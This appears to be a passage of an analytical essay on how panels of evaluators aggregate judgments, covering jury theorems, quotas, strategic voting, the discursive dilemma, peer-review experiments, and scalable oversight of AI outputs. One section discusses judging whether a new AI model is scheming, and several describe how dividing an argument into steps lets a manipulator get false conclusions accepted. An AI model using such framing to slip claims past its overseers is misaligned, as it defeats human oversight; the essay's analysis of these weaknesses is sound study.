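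The panel may not be making a mistake, because the evaluators would have heard the same words and cast the same votes if the system had asserted a false claim. If the median prior of 0.1 is accurate, one in ten claims of this kind is true. Among those the system asserts, 31% are true, so a group that rejects them all is right 69% of the time. A group can therefore miss every surprising truth while following the policy that makes the fewest errors. The policy is bad if the low priors are inaccurate, or if missing these truths does more harm than the threshold allows for.

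### How average accuracy hides the problem

An evaluator's chance of being right depends on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general competence, the chance of being right across all questions, from specific competence, the chance given the facts of a particular case. General competence is an average of specific competence, and a good average can include cases where most people are wrong. An organisation therefore can't conclude that Condorcet's theorem applies just because its evaluators are right more than half the time.

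Suppose that evaluators judge 90% of claims correctly with probability 0.8. The other 10% are surprising truths, which they accept with probability 0.4. Their average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Putting 0.76 into Condorcet's formula would suggest that a panel of 101 is practically never wrong. These are the actual results:

| Panel size | Right on ordinary claims | Right on surprising truths | Right overall |
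|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 88.0% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 20% | 91.8% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 15% | 91.5% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 90.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

Overall accuracy peaks at 17 members. Beyond that size, panels make almost no errors on ordinary claims, but they reject more surprising truths as they grow. An organisation that moved from single evaluators to panels of 101 and tested them on a random sample of claims would still see accuracy rise from 76% to 90%, so it would have little reason to suspect a problem. To find the problem, it would have to score surprising truths separately, which requires finding out which of its rejected claims were true.

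The example breaks the main condition of a later jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls a tendency to competence. Specific competence must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. When this holds, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, though even groups of unlimited size can be wrong. In the example, evaluators have an accuracy of 0.4 on a tenth of claims and 0.6 on none. If they also had an accuracy of 0.6 on another tenth, a larger panel's gains on those claims would exactly cancel its losses on the surprising truths.

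Whether the condition holds depends partly on which claims reach the panel. A developer might reasonably let software handle routine outputs and send people only the ones that look odd. The panel would then see a much higher share of correct but surprising claims than the evaluators' general record is based on, and adding members could lower its overall accuracy from the start.

### Many readers of one output

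Condorcet's other condition, independence, fails when everyone relies on the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, ask the reader to imagine knowing that a defendant is guilty and then learning that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The reader would naturally infer that the evidence in court was highly misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not help predict the eleventh.

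In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. They compare each juror with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with this observer, and jurors misinterpret the evidence independently of one another. As the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to agree with the ideal observer. The majority's probability of being right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and cannot exceed it.

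Suppose that an AI system's outputs point to the truth 90% of the time and that each reader interprets an output correctly with probability 0.7. A single reader is right 66% of the time, a majority of five 77%, and a majority of 25 about 89%. As more readers are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 90%. Voting removes the readers' mistakes about the output, but if the output is misleading, careful readers will agree on the wrong answer.

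Dietrich and List also calculate how much an outsider can learn from the verdict. In the terms used here, the likelihood ratio of a unanimous acceptance can never exceed

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence supports the claim} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence supports the claim} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

For the AI's reply about airliners, this limit is 9, the likelihood ratio of the reply itself. However many people read and accept the reply, their votes can't justify more confidence than the reply alone would. Similarly, if a court requires more certainty than its evidence can support, even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction.

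The model assumes that each body of evidence has one ideal interpretation. This is doubtful when priors differ, because two sound evaluators can understand a reply equally well and still disagree about whether to accept the claim. A group can therefore reject a true claim even when the evidence supports it, as the panels given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 did. Adding more readers of the same reply would not help if the evidence is misleading or the priors are low.

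Mathematical proofs are a partial exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that logical facts alone determine whether a mathematical conjecture is true. A complete proof would never mislead an ideal reader, so any errors come from the actual readers, and a large enough group could in principle become almost certain to judge the proof correctly. But each reader must still be more likely to be right than wrong, and readers may share a blind spot. If the AI only states that a theorem is true, without a proof, two hundred mathematicians have no more evidence than one.

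### Talking before the vote

Discussion could help if the people who find a claim plausible know something that the others don't. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models people who hold separate pieces of evidence for two options and favour whichever option has more pieces. Only those who disagree with the current majority speak up, and they reveal only evidence for their own view.

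In one of their examples, there are nine pieces of evidence, five for the better option and four for the worse, and three people start with three pieces each. Two of them have two pieces for the better option and one for the worse, so the majority favors the better option. The third person disagrees and shares two pieces for the worse option. Each of the others now has three pieces for the worse option and two for the better, so they change their minds. Everyone now agrees on the wrong answer, and the discussion stops. The first two people never share their four pieces for the better option, because they had no reason to speak while they were in the majority and now they believe the opposite.

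Larger groups can recover from this. If enough people still support the better option after the reversal, they become the dissenters and reveal their own evidence, and in the long run all the evidence is likely to become public. The outcome depends on how the evidence was distributed among the members at the start.

This is fairly encouraging when a claim is surprising but true, because its supporters usually start in the minority and would be the first to speak. But a supporter who accepts the claim only because of a higher prior has no evidence to share that would change a sound evaluator's mind.

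People may also copy each other's opinions without exchanging evidence. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) models voters who start with no information and repeatedly adopt or oppose the views of people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. The majority can be less accurate than if the voters had listened only to the leaders. In simulations, accuracy was lower in networks with a few highly connected members and higher where people interacted mainly with their neighbours. The well-connected members make votes more alike, so a thousand votes may reflect only a few independent judgments.

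### Should a crowd review new research?

A dispute about scientific publishing involves the same mathematics. Journals usually rely on an editor and one to three referees. Arvan and colleagues propose that researchers post their papers publicly and let anyone review them. They expect this to bring more reviewers per paper, and use three jury theorems to argue that more reviewers would judge quality better.

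The first model applies Condorcet's theorem to reviewers voting on whether a paper is good. In the second, each reviewer gives a numerical score that equals the paper's quality plus random error. If the variance of one score is σ², the variance of the average of n independent scores is σ²/n, so a crowd is less likely than one reviewer to rank two papers in the wrong order. In the third, reviewers assess many features of a paper, and each reviewer has biases about which combinations of features are valuable. Arvan and colleagues assume that these biases average to zero across reviewers, so the biases cancel out as the crowd grows.

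They defend the assumption that reviewers are competent by pointing out that journals depend on it too. If researchers could not recognise good papers more often than chance, a journal might as well publish at random. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts referees but not crowds. But it establishes only general competence. Defenders of journals could accept it and still deny that reviewers are competent to judge unusual papers.

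Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, offers a counterexample of this kind. In Muller's model, established scientists favour work consistent with their own, and the probability that a revolutionary idea gets published tends to zero as the number of reviewers grows. Muller also objects that Arvan and colleagues appeal to the benefits of diversity without representing it in their model. That seems a little harsh, since their third theorem allows reviewers to have different biases. However, the theorem assumes that those biases cancel, which is the point in dispute.

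A small change to the second theorem shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a revolutionary paper deserves 7 out of 10 and needs an average score of 6 to succeed. Reviewers undervalue it by 2 points on average, so their scores average 5, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, a single reviewer gives it at least 6 about 31% of the time. The average of three reviewers reaches 6 about 19% of the time, and the average of 25 only 0.6%. As Arvan and colleagues say, a larger crowd reduces random error, but this paper can succeed only if random error raises its average score from 5 to at least 6.

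So the dispute depends on whether the average reviewer leans against revolutionary work. Arvan and colleagues argue that a crowd would lean less than journal referees do, because journals tend to choose accomplished specialists with an interest in keeping their own views influential. Suppose these specialists would accept a particular revolutionary paper with probability 0.3 and other reviewers with probability 0.6. A large random crowd will almost certainly accept the paper if more than two-thirds of its members are non-specialists and almost certainly reject it if fewer are. Opening up review could get the paper accepted, but only if it changes the mix of reviewers as well as their number. Arvan and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence on how reliable crowd reviewers are.

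Muller's result also doesn't show that small panels treat revolutionary work well. If each referee accepts a paper with probability 0.4, a majority of three accepts it only 35% of the time. Another advantage of journals is that authors can try again elsewhere. As Arvan and colleagues note, journals normally ignore reviews from other journals that have already rejected a paper. An author who tries up to five journals, each with three new referees, has an 89% chance of eventual acceptance. A poor paper that each referee accepts with probability 0.2 has a 42% chance under the same conditions. Repeated submission therefore gets many surprising truths published, along with a lot of bad work, and a single permanent crowd score would remove the chance to resubmit.

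Under Arvan and colleagues' proposal, however, a low crowd score wouldn't stop anyone from reading the paper. They would also publish an average from recognised experts, so readers could take a large gap between the two scores as a possible sign of a mob or groupthink. Muller's objection therefore has less force when crowd review guides what people read than when its verdict decides whether to keep or discard a claim, as it often would for an AI system's output. How strongly real reviewers lean against novel work is an empirical question.

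### What a quota can and cannot fix

If a majority vote rejects too many true claims, requiring fewer acceptances can help when evaluators have independent evidence. Suppose that five evaluators give a claim a prior of 0.5, use an acceptance threshold of 0.5 and each run their own check. The check is favourable with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. A favourable check has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the evaluator's probability to 0.75, so they accept. An unfavourable check has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers it to 0.33, so they reject.

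The likelihood ratio of exactly k acceptances among the five is 3 multiplied by itself k times and halved once for each rejection:

$$3^k \times 0.5^{\,5-k}$$

| Quota | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Likelihood ratio when the claim just meets the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 67% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 91% | 26% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 68% | 6% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.7% | 41 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.03% | 243 |

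Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false acceptances, but it rejects 92% of true claims. A claim with four acceptances and one rejection fails, although that result is 41 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. A quota of one is too lenient, since it accepts a claim with one acceptance and four rejections, even though that result is evidence against the claim.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule minimises errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand and voters are as good at recognising truths as falsehoods. These evaluators recognise 60% of truths and 80% of falsehoods, so a favourable vote is stronger evidence than an unfavourable one. If half of all claims are true, requiring two favourable votes gives an error rate of 17.5%, slightly lower than the 18.8% from requiring three. Requiring unanimity gives an error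 rate of 46%, little better than the 50% from rejecting every claim.

The quota matters even more in a larger group. With 101 evaluators of the same kind, about 61 will accept a true claim and about 20 will accept a false one. A quota of 41 separates the two almost perfectly, while a quota of 70 would reject nearly every true claim. A well-chosen quota could also get some surprising truths accepted. If 40% of evaluators accept these truths and 10% accept comparable falsehoods, a large group can tell them apart by requiring a quarter of its members to accept, although a majority would reject both.

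No quota can separate true claims from false ones when evaluators have only the AI's assertion to go on. In the opening example, 40% of the population accept the claim whether or not it is true, so a large panel with a quota below 40% would accept every claim of this kind that the AI makes. Choosing the right quota also requires knowing roughly how often evaluators accept truths and falsehoods, and the rates for routine claims may be a poor guide to the rates for surprising ones. A low quota is also easier to manipulate, because a manipulator needs fewer people to reach it.

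Even with independent checks, sound evaluators can reject a claim that their combined evidence strongly supports. Suppose the same five people each have a prior of 0.1 and all five checks are favourable. Each evaluator reaches a posterior of only 0.25 and rejects the claim, so it gets no votes and fails under every possible quota. Yet the five checks together have a likelihood ratio of 243, which would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.96. This is a much clearer failure than rejecting a bare assertion, because the evaluators have good evidence between them and lose it by reporting only their verdicts.

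### When a vote decides the outcome

So far, every evaluator has voted for what they personally believe, which economists call sincere voting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, show that sincere voting can be irrational even when everyone wants the group to be right. In their model, at least one voter could do better by voting differently if the others still voted sincerely, so sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium.

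A vote changes the outcome only when the others are split in a particular way, and that split is itself evidence. Suppose one of the five evaluators with priors of 0.5 gets an unfavourable check. Under majority rule, their vote matters only if the other four divide two against two. If the others vote sincerely, that split has a likelihood ratio of 3² × 0.5² = 2.25. Multiplying by the evaluator's own ratio of 0.5 gives 1.125, or a posterior of 0.53. The evaluator should therefore vote to accept the claim, even though their own check alone suggests it is probably false.

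The argument is much stronger under unanimity, where a vote matters only if the other four evaluators have all accepted. Their acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 81, so in that case the evaluator should be 98% confident that the claim is true, even after an unfavourable check. With a quota of two, a vote matters when exactly one of the others accepts, and the evaluator should follow their own check. In this example, two is the only quota under which sincere voting is rational, and it is also the quota that produces the fewest errors.

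If every evaluator accepted for this reason, all claims would pass and the other votes would no longer contain any information. A stable outcome lies somewhere in between. Suppose that evaluators always accept after a favourable check and accept with probability m after an unfavourable one. Under unanimity, those with unfavourable checks are indifferent between voting either way when

$$0.5 \times \left(\frac{0.6+0.4m}{0.2+0.8m}\right)^4 = 1$$

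which gives m of about 0.66. The five evaluators then accept 48% of truths and 20% of falsehoods, compared with 8% and 0.03% under sincere voting. A rule meant to guard against false acceptance now lets through one falsehood in five.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument about criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent*, showing that requiring unanimity may make both kinds of error highly probable and that larger juries may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. The same happens here. A group of twelve evaluators accepts 23% of falsehoods. As the group grows without limit, that share approaches 25%, and the group still rejects half of all truths.

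Strategic voting can produce fewer errors than sincere voting. If half of all claims are true, it reduces the five evaluators' total error rate under unanimity from 46% to 36%. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) shows more generally that when voters want the same thing and sincere voting would lead to good decisions, some equilibrium does too. This result removes much of the threat that strategic voting poses to Condorcet's theorem, but a group can still choose a poor voting rule.

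The case against unanimity also depends on the procedure. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for mistrials or communication between jurors. Under some conditions, sincere voting then becomes an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. The possibility of a mistrial matters because a lone vote to acquit no longer secures an acquittal, and a lone vote to convict can also prevent a verdict. Meirowitz and Acharya (2015) add voters who receive no evidence and find that informed voters can then vote sincerely if the electorate is large enough.

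These models mostly concern people with the same aims but different evidence. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that Austen-Smith and Banks also assume that the most widely available signal is the correct one, which rules out many surprising truths. A further difficulty is that evaluators with different priors might disagree about whether to accept a claim even after sharing all their evidence.

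The inference an evaluator should draw from being decisive then depends on why the others voted as they did, which the votes alone don't show. If the other four accepted because their own checks were favourable, a sceptic has good reason to join them. If they had only the AI's assertion and higher priors, the sceptic learns nothing new about the claim from their acceptance, unless those priors came from knowledge the sceptic lacks.

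## When every step is accepted and the conclusion is rejected

An AI system can give an argument for its claim instead of a bare assertion, and evaluators can then vote on the steps as well as on the conclusion. Suppose a system argues that an old bridge may carry heavier lorries. The regulations allow this exactly when the steel is sound, the foundations are stable and the deck is strong enough, and the system argues for each of these in turn. Three engineers read the argument, and each finds a different step unconvincing:

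| | Steel sound? | Foundations stable? | Deck strong enough? | Heavier lorries allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Engineer B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Engineer C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Votes | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 3–0 against |

Each engineer is consistent, since anyone who rejects a step must also reject the conclusion. But if the group follows the majority on all four questions, it accepts three steps and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

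The problem arises only when the conclusion depends on every step. A mathematician can find a gap in a proof and still believe the theorem for other reasons. But if the question is whether the proof is correct, one bad step is enough to answer no, and a panel of mathematicians could end up in the same position as the engineers.

### From contract law to an impossibility theorem

Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that a court will decide consistently from case to case if each of its judges does, but that the court's coherence does not follow as simply from the judges' coherence. In a later example they gave, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both, another finds only a contract, and the third finds only a breach. One majority therefore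 finds a contract and another finds a breach, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, called this the doctrinal paradox and suggested that judges hold a "metavote" on whether to decide by issue or by outcome, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more. This may not help much if the judges already know which method produces the outcome they want. In the contract case, the two judges who favour the defendant could vote to decide by outcome.

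List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, showed that the difficulty extends well beyond courts and majority voting. One of their examples has the same pattern as the bridge, with three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The general problem is now known as the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining people's judgments on connected questions can meet all of these conditions:

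- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of individual judgments, provided that each person answers every question, is consistent and accepts whatever follows from their other judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
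- **Collective rationality:** the group also answers every question, is consistent and accepts whatever follows from its other judgments.

The contract case shows why. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two that there was a breach, and two that these are not both true. Because the three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has to accept the opposite of the third, that there was both a contract and a breach, even though it has accepted neither.

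A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of the conditions. It could let a chair decide, which violates anonymity, or require a large majority for any verdict. List and Pettit report that for k questions, requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the votes prevents contradictions. The bridge case has four questions, so a verdict would need more than three-quarters of the votes, and the three engineers would reach no verdict on any of the steps.

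Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up, since there is no obvious reason to treat a conclusion the same way as the steps that support it. Under premise-based voting, the group votes on the steps and accepts whatever follows. Under conclusion-based voting, it votes only on the conclusion. The engineers would approve the heavier lorries under the first method and reject them under the second.

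Sound evaluators can produce the same pattern without disagreeing. Someone who gives each of three independent steps a probability of 0.75 gives the conclusion a probability of about 0.42. If they accept only claims with a probability above 0.5, they accept every step and reject the conclusion. Three engineers with these beliefs would be unanimous in approving each step and rejecting the conclusion. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't cover such people, because it assumes that individuals accept whatever follows from the claims they accept.

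### Which vote finds the truth

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, compared the two methods using Condorcet's assumptions. Each voter judges each step correctly with a probability above one half, and all these judgments are independent. Here is what happens with three steps if that probability is 0.7:

| Panel size | True conclusion accepted, voting on steps | True conclusion accepted, voting on conclusion | False conclusion accepted, voting on steps | False conclusion accepted, voting on conclusion |
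|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 48% | 27% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 59% | 22% | 11% | 3% |
| 25 | 95% | 5% | 2% | almost 0% |

Each false conclusion in the table has exactly one false step. When all three steps are true, a voter accepts the conclusion only if they judge all three correctly. The probability of that is 0.7³, or 0.34, which is below one half, so the larger the panel, the more likely it is to reject the true conclusion. Voting on the steps avoids this because most voters are right about each one.

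For conclusion-based voting to work in a large group, voters' accuracy on each of k steps must exceed

$$\sqrt[k]{0.5}$$

When a group votes only on the conclusion, a majority is likely to accept a correct argument only if each evaluator has a better than even chance of accepting every step. If evaluators judge each step independently, they need a per-step accuracy above about 0.79 for three steps, 0.93 for ten and 0.993 for a hundred, so long arguments require extremely accurate evaluators.

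Sound evaluators would reject even more true conclusions than List's voters, who accept a conclusion whenever they accept all its steps. Suppose each of three steps has a prior of 0.5 and each evaluator runs their own check on each step, which is right 70% of the time. Even an evaluator whose three checks are all favourable gives the conclusion a posterior of only 0.34, so at a threshold of 0.5 nobody votes for it. If 25 such evaluators voted on the steps instead, they would accept 95% of true conclusions.

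Premise-based voting is not always right either. Under the same assumptions, a 2–1 vote for a step is no stronger evidence than one favourable check, because two of the three votes cancel out. The engineers' votes therefore give each step a probability of 0.7 and the conclusion 0.34, so they should reject it. But if 25 engineers voted 17–8 for every step, each step would be more than 99.9% likely to be true. As many as 24 of the 25 might still reject the conclusion, and they would probably be wrong.

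Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, found that conclusion-based voting can be more accurate overall than voting on the steps when the group is small, its members are not very competent and true conclusions are rare. With five voters and the false conclusions used in the table, it makes fewer errors if less than about a fifth of conclusions are true. If a tenth are true, its error rate is 10%, against 14% for voting on the steps. But rejecting every conclusion unread would also give an error rate of 10%, so this result is only a weak reason to prefer conclusion-based voting.

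Conclusion-based voting also benefits from mistakes that happen to lead to the right answer. Suppose only the steel is bad, but the engineers approve the steel and fail the foundations. They rightly keep heavy lorries off the bridge, but the owner may then repair the foundations and ask them to approve the bridge again. Bovens and Rabinowicz showed that premise-based voting is at least as good as conclusion-based voting at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If most voters are right about every step, then each step is judged correctly by a majority, but the reverse need not hold. In the table's example of five voters and one false step, voting on the steps correctly rejects the conclusion 89% of the time, but the group is right about all three steps only 59% of the time.

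These results depend heavily on voters judging each step independently of the other steps. List notes that the two methods always agree if each voter is right about every step or wrong about every step. But real views can be quite scattered. List cites a study of three environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot, in which fewer than 6% of sampled voters supported the winning combination of results.

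### Choosing where to divide an argument

Under premise-based voting, the engineers approve heavier lorries even though none of them thinks the bridge can carry such lorries safely. The same can happen in larger groups. In a group of 99, a different 33 could reject each of the three steps, so that every step passes 66–33 and nobody supports the conclusion. A higher quota prevents this only for short arguments. With ten steps, a different tenth of the group could reject each one, and every step would still pass a 90% quota.

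A manipulator who can choose how to divide an argument can get every step accepted even when evaluators agree that the conclusion is unlikely. Suppose sound evaluators all think a claim is 10% likely, and they accept any step they consider at least 50% likely. If the manipulator divides the claim into four parts, each about 56% likely given the parts before it, the evaluators will accept every part. They could prevent this by raising the threshold for each part to 84%, which keeps the probability of all four at about 50% or more. With a hundred parts, however, the threshold would have to be 99.3%, and careful evaluators would reject many true steps.

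*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives an example in which replacing one question with two reverses a board's conclusion. A central bank's chair wants its three-member board to conclude that prices will rise, but two members disagree. The chair asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would cause inflation. One doubter expects no growth, and the other denies that growth would cause inflation. Both propositions pass 2–1, and together they imply that prices will rise. The chair might sincerely believe this and might even be right, so the same method could get a surprising truth accepted.

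Requiring the new questions to settle everything that the old ones did would not solve the problem. *Judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2006) describes a cabinet in which most ministers think the country can afford a budget deficit and most oppose raising education spending. If the cabinet votes on those two questions, it rejects the extra spending. The second question could instead be whether spending should rise if and only if the country can afford a deficit. The new pair of questions settles the same matters as the old pair, and no minister has changed their mind, but the cabinet is now committed to more spending.

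Dietrich's later paper proves that this vulnerability is very hard to remove. Suppose a rule always gives complete and consistent verdicts and respects unanimous ones. Suppose also that changing the questions can never reverse an explicit verdict, or anything that all members accept, even implicitly. For almost any set of connected questions, such a rule must copy one member's judgments.

Dividing an argument more finely can also lead a group to reject a step it would otherwise accept. Suppose the steel is sound if either the original certificate or a recent test is reliable. One engineer trusts only the certificate, another trusts only the test, and the third trusts neither. A vote on the steel passes 2–1, but separate votes on the certificate and the test both fail 1–2. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this instability and leave open how serious it is. Someone who wants to suppress a true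 claim can exploit it without introducing any new evidence. An evaluator can also block a conclusion they dislike by voting against a step they believe, which they have no reason to do when the group votes directly on the conclusion.

### Breaking a hard question into smaller ones

Many scalable oversight methods depend on dividing questions in this way. Bowkis and colleagues examine how this might work for the question of whether a new AI model is scheming, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. One of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a specially built test model reveals about the new model. Experts could easily disagree about the answer, and a wrong one could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

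Bowkis and colleagues reply that dividing the question is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

Dividing a question into steps can make a single evaluator less accurate, even when each step is easier to judge than the whole. Suppose the evaluator would accept a true conclusion 60% of the time when judging it as a whole, and judges each of three steps correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the evaluator gets all three steps right only 51% of the time. Dividing the question would help only if accuracy on each step were above 84%.

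Groups can gain much more. Twenty-five such evaluators accept the true conclusion 85% of the time when they vote on the whole question, and more than 99% of the time when they vote on each step. Majority voting corrects individual errors at each step before they can accumulate, but it can't correct for misleading evidence that the evaluators share. If each step has an independent 10% chance of resting on such evidence, even an unlimited number of evaluators would accept a true three-step conclusion only 73% of the time, and a true ten-step conclusion only 35%.

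Errors on different steps may also have a common cause. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI-written studies may share flaws because the systems that wrote them share training data and methods, and that their reviewers may share biases. When an argument needs every step, a common cause makes the group less likely to reject a true conclusion than separate causes would. If one faulty assumption accounted for the whole 10% risk on all ten steps, the group would accept the true conclusion 90% of the time instead of 35%.

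The effect is the opposite when several studies each support the same conclusion, as they often would in a safety assessment. If ten studies each have an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is one in ten. Reviewers could judge every study correctly on its own and still greatly underestimate the risk. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine this kind of evidence. The group could also vote on whether the ten studies together show that the model is safe, but that question may be nearly as hard as the original one.

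The case for dividing questions is therefore strongest for something like a mathematical proof, where people can check each step separately and logic determines what follows. It is much weaker for a safety assessment that depends on experts' judgment about how the evidence fits together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but other people find difficult. The debate experiments on COVID-19 claims didn't test whether the parts were easier to judge, because the judges gave verdicts only on whole claims. A good test would report accuracy on the hardest steps as well as average accuracy, because a large group will almost certainly accept a false conclusion if 60% of evaluators believe its only false step.

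## What peer review shows about rejected truths

The voting models use assumed numbers for how evaluators behave. Scientific peer review provides some measured ones, because journals and conferences regularly ask several experts to judge the same work, and researchers have sometimes run experiments on these reviewers.

A panel may reject a paper because the paper is bad. It may also reject a good paper through noise, meaning that other reviewers of the same kind would have accepted it, or through prior-driven bias, meaning that reviewers mark it down because they don't believe its result. Adding reviewers reduces noise but makes a shared bias more likely to decide the outcome, so it matters which of the two caused the rejection.

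### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has measured noise directly twice. In 2014 its organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%, as Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, give these results for 882 papers:

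| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, so a rerun would have changed about half of the conference programme.

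Being more selective made the committees' choices more arbitrary. One set of committees picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other set picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

If each paper either deserved a place or didn't, one committee must have been wrong whenever the two disagreed, so at least 203 of the 1,764 decisions (11.5%) were errors. The experiment can't show how many more there were, because both committees could have been wrong about the same paper.

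Most of the disagreements were probably not about whether a paper was correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the other committee's reviews to the senior reviewers who had recommended the decisions, and received replies about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the replies, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. The conference accepted papers that only one committee wanted unless they had a fatal flaw, and rejected just four for that reason. In some cases, though, one committee noticed an incorrect proof or a faulty method that the other missed.

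To find the source of the noise in the 2014 scores, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part that the paper's reviewers shared, a part that reflected the reviewer's general generosity, and a part particular to that reviewer and that paper. After they removed generosity, the variance was 1.28 for the shared part and 1.27 for the particular part, so about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion.

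That may understate the problem. If personal opinions were independent, the average scores of two three-person committees should have a correlation of

$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75$$

The actual averages had a correlation of 0.55. Reviewers seem to have agreed more with members of their own committee than with other people who read the same paper. Discussion within each committee is one possible reason.

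No conference appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) counts the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements, and the experiment that NeurIPS (2026) describes to its current reviewers is about their use of language models. Huang simulated pairs of committees from public scores at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. The same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision, so the ICLR estimates may be somewhat low.

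In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion from the ratings reviewers gave before authors replied. In their simulations, a paper in the top tenth by quality had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027. If the 2027 conference were rerun, only 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again. The two analyses are compatible because Huang used final ratings, in which Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend.

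Much of the decline came in 2027, when ICLR used a coarser rating scale and papers had fewer reviews. Returning to the previous number of reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%, and would use about fifty years of researchers' working time.

### Agreement without accuracy

In their model, Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers agree on. If all the reviewers undervalue a surprising result, the paper counts as poor and its rejection as correct. Experiments with duplicate committees have the same limitation.

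In the earlier example, each evaluator accepts a surprising truth with probability 0.4. Two evaluators agree on it 52% of the time. Two panels of 101 evaluators, each deciding by majority, agree roughly 96% of the time, but nearly always by rejecting it. An organisation that measured only consistency would wrongly conclude that the larger panels had solved its problem.

Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point with two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain, which would be consistent but wrong. If errors are unavoidable, Cortes and Lawrence prefer some inconsistency, because it keeps reviewers from excluding the same kind of good paper every time. This preference is reasonable when authors can submit again elsewhere, but less comforting when a single verdict is final.

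Consistency is also a poor reason to replace human reviewers with AI ones. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than the NeurIPS committees. But in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), GPT-4o gave almost all the ICLR papers it reviewed a 6 or 7 out of 10, including those that human reviewers considered weak. Two such reviewers would nearly always agree, but their scores would give an editor very little help in choosing between papers.

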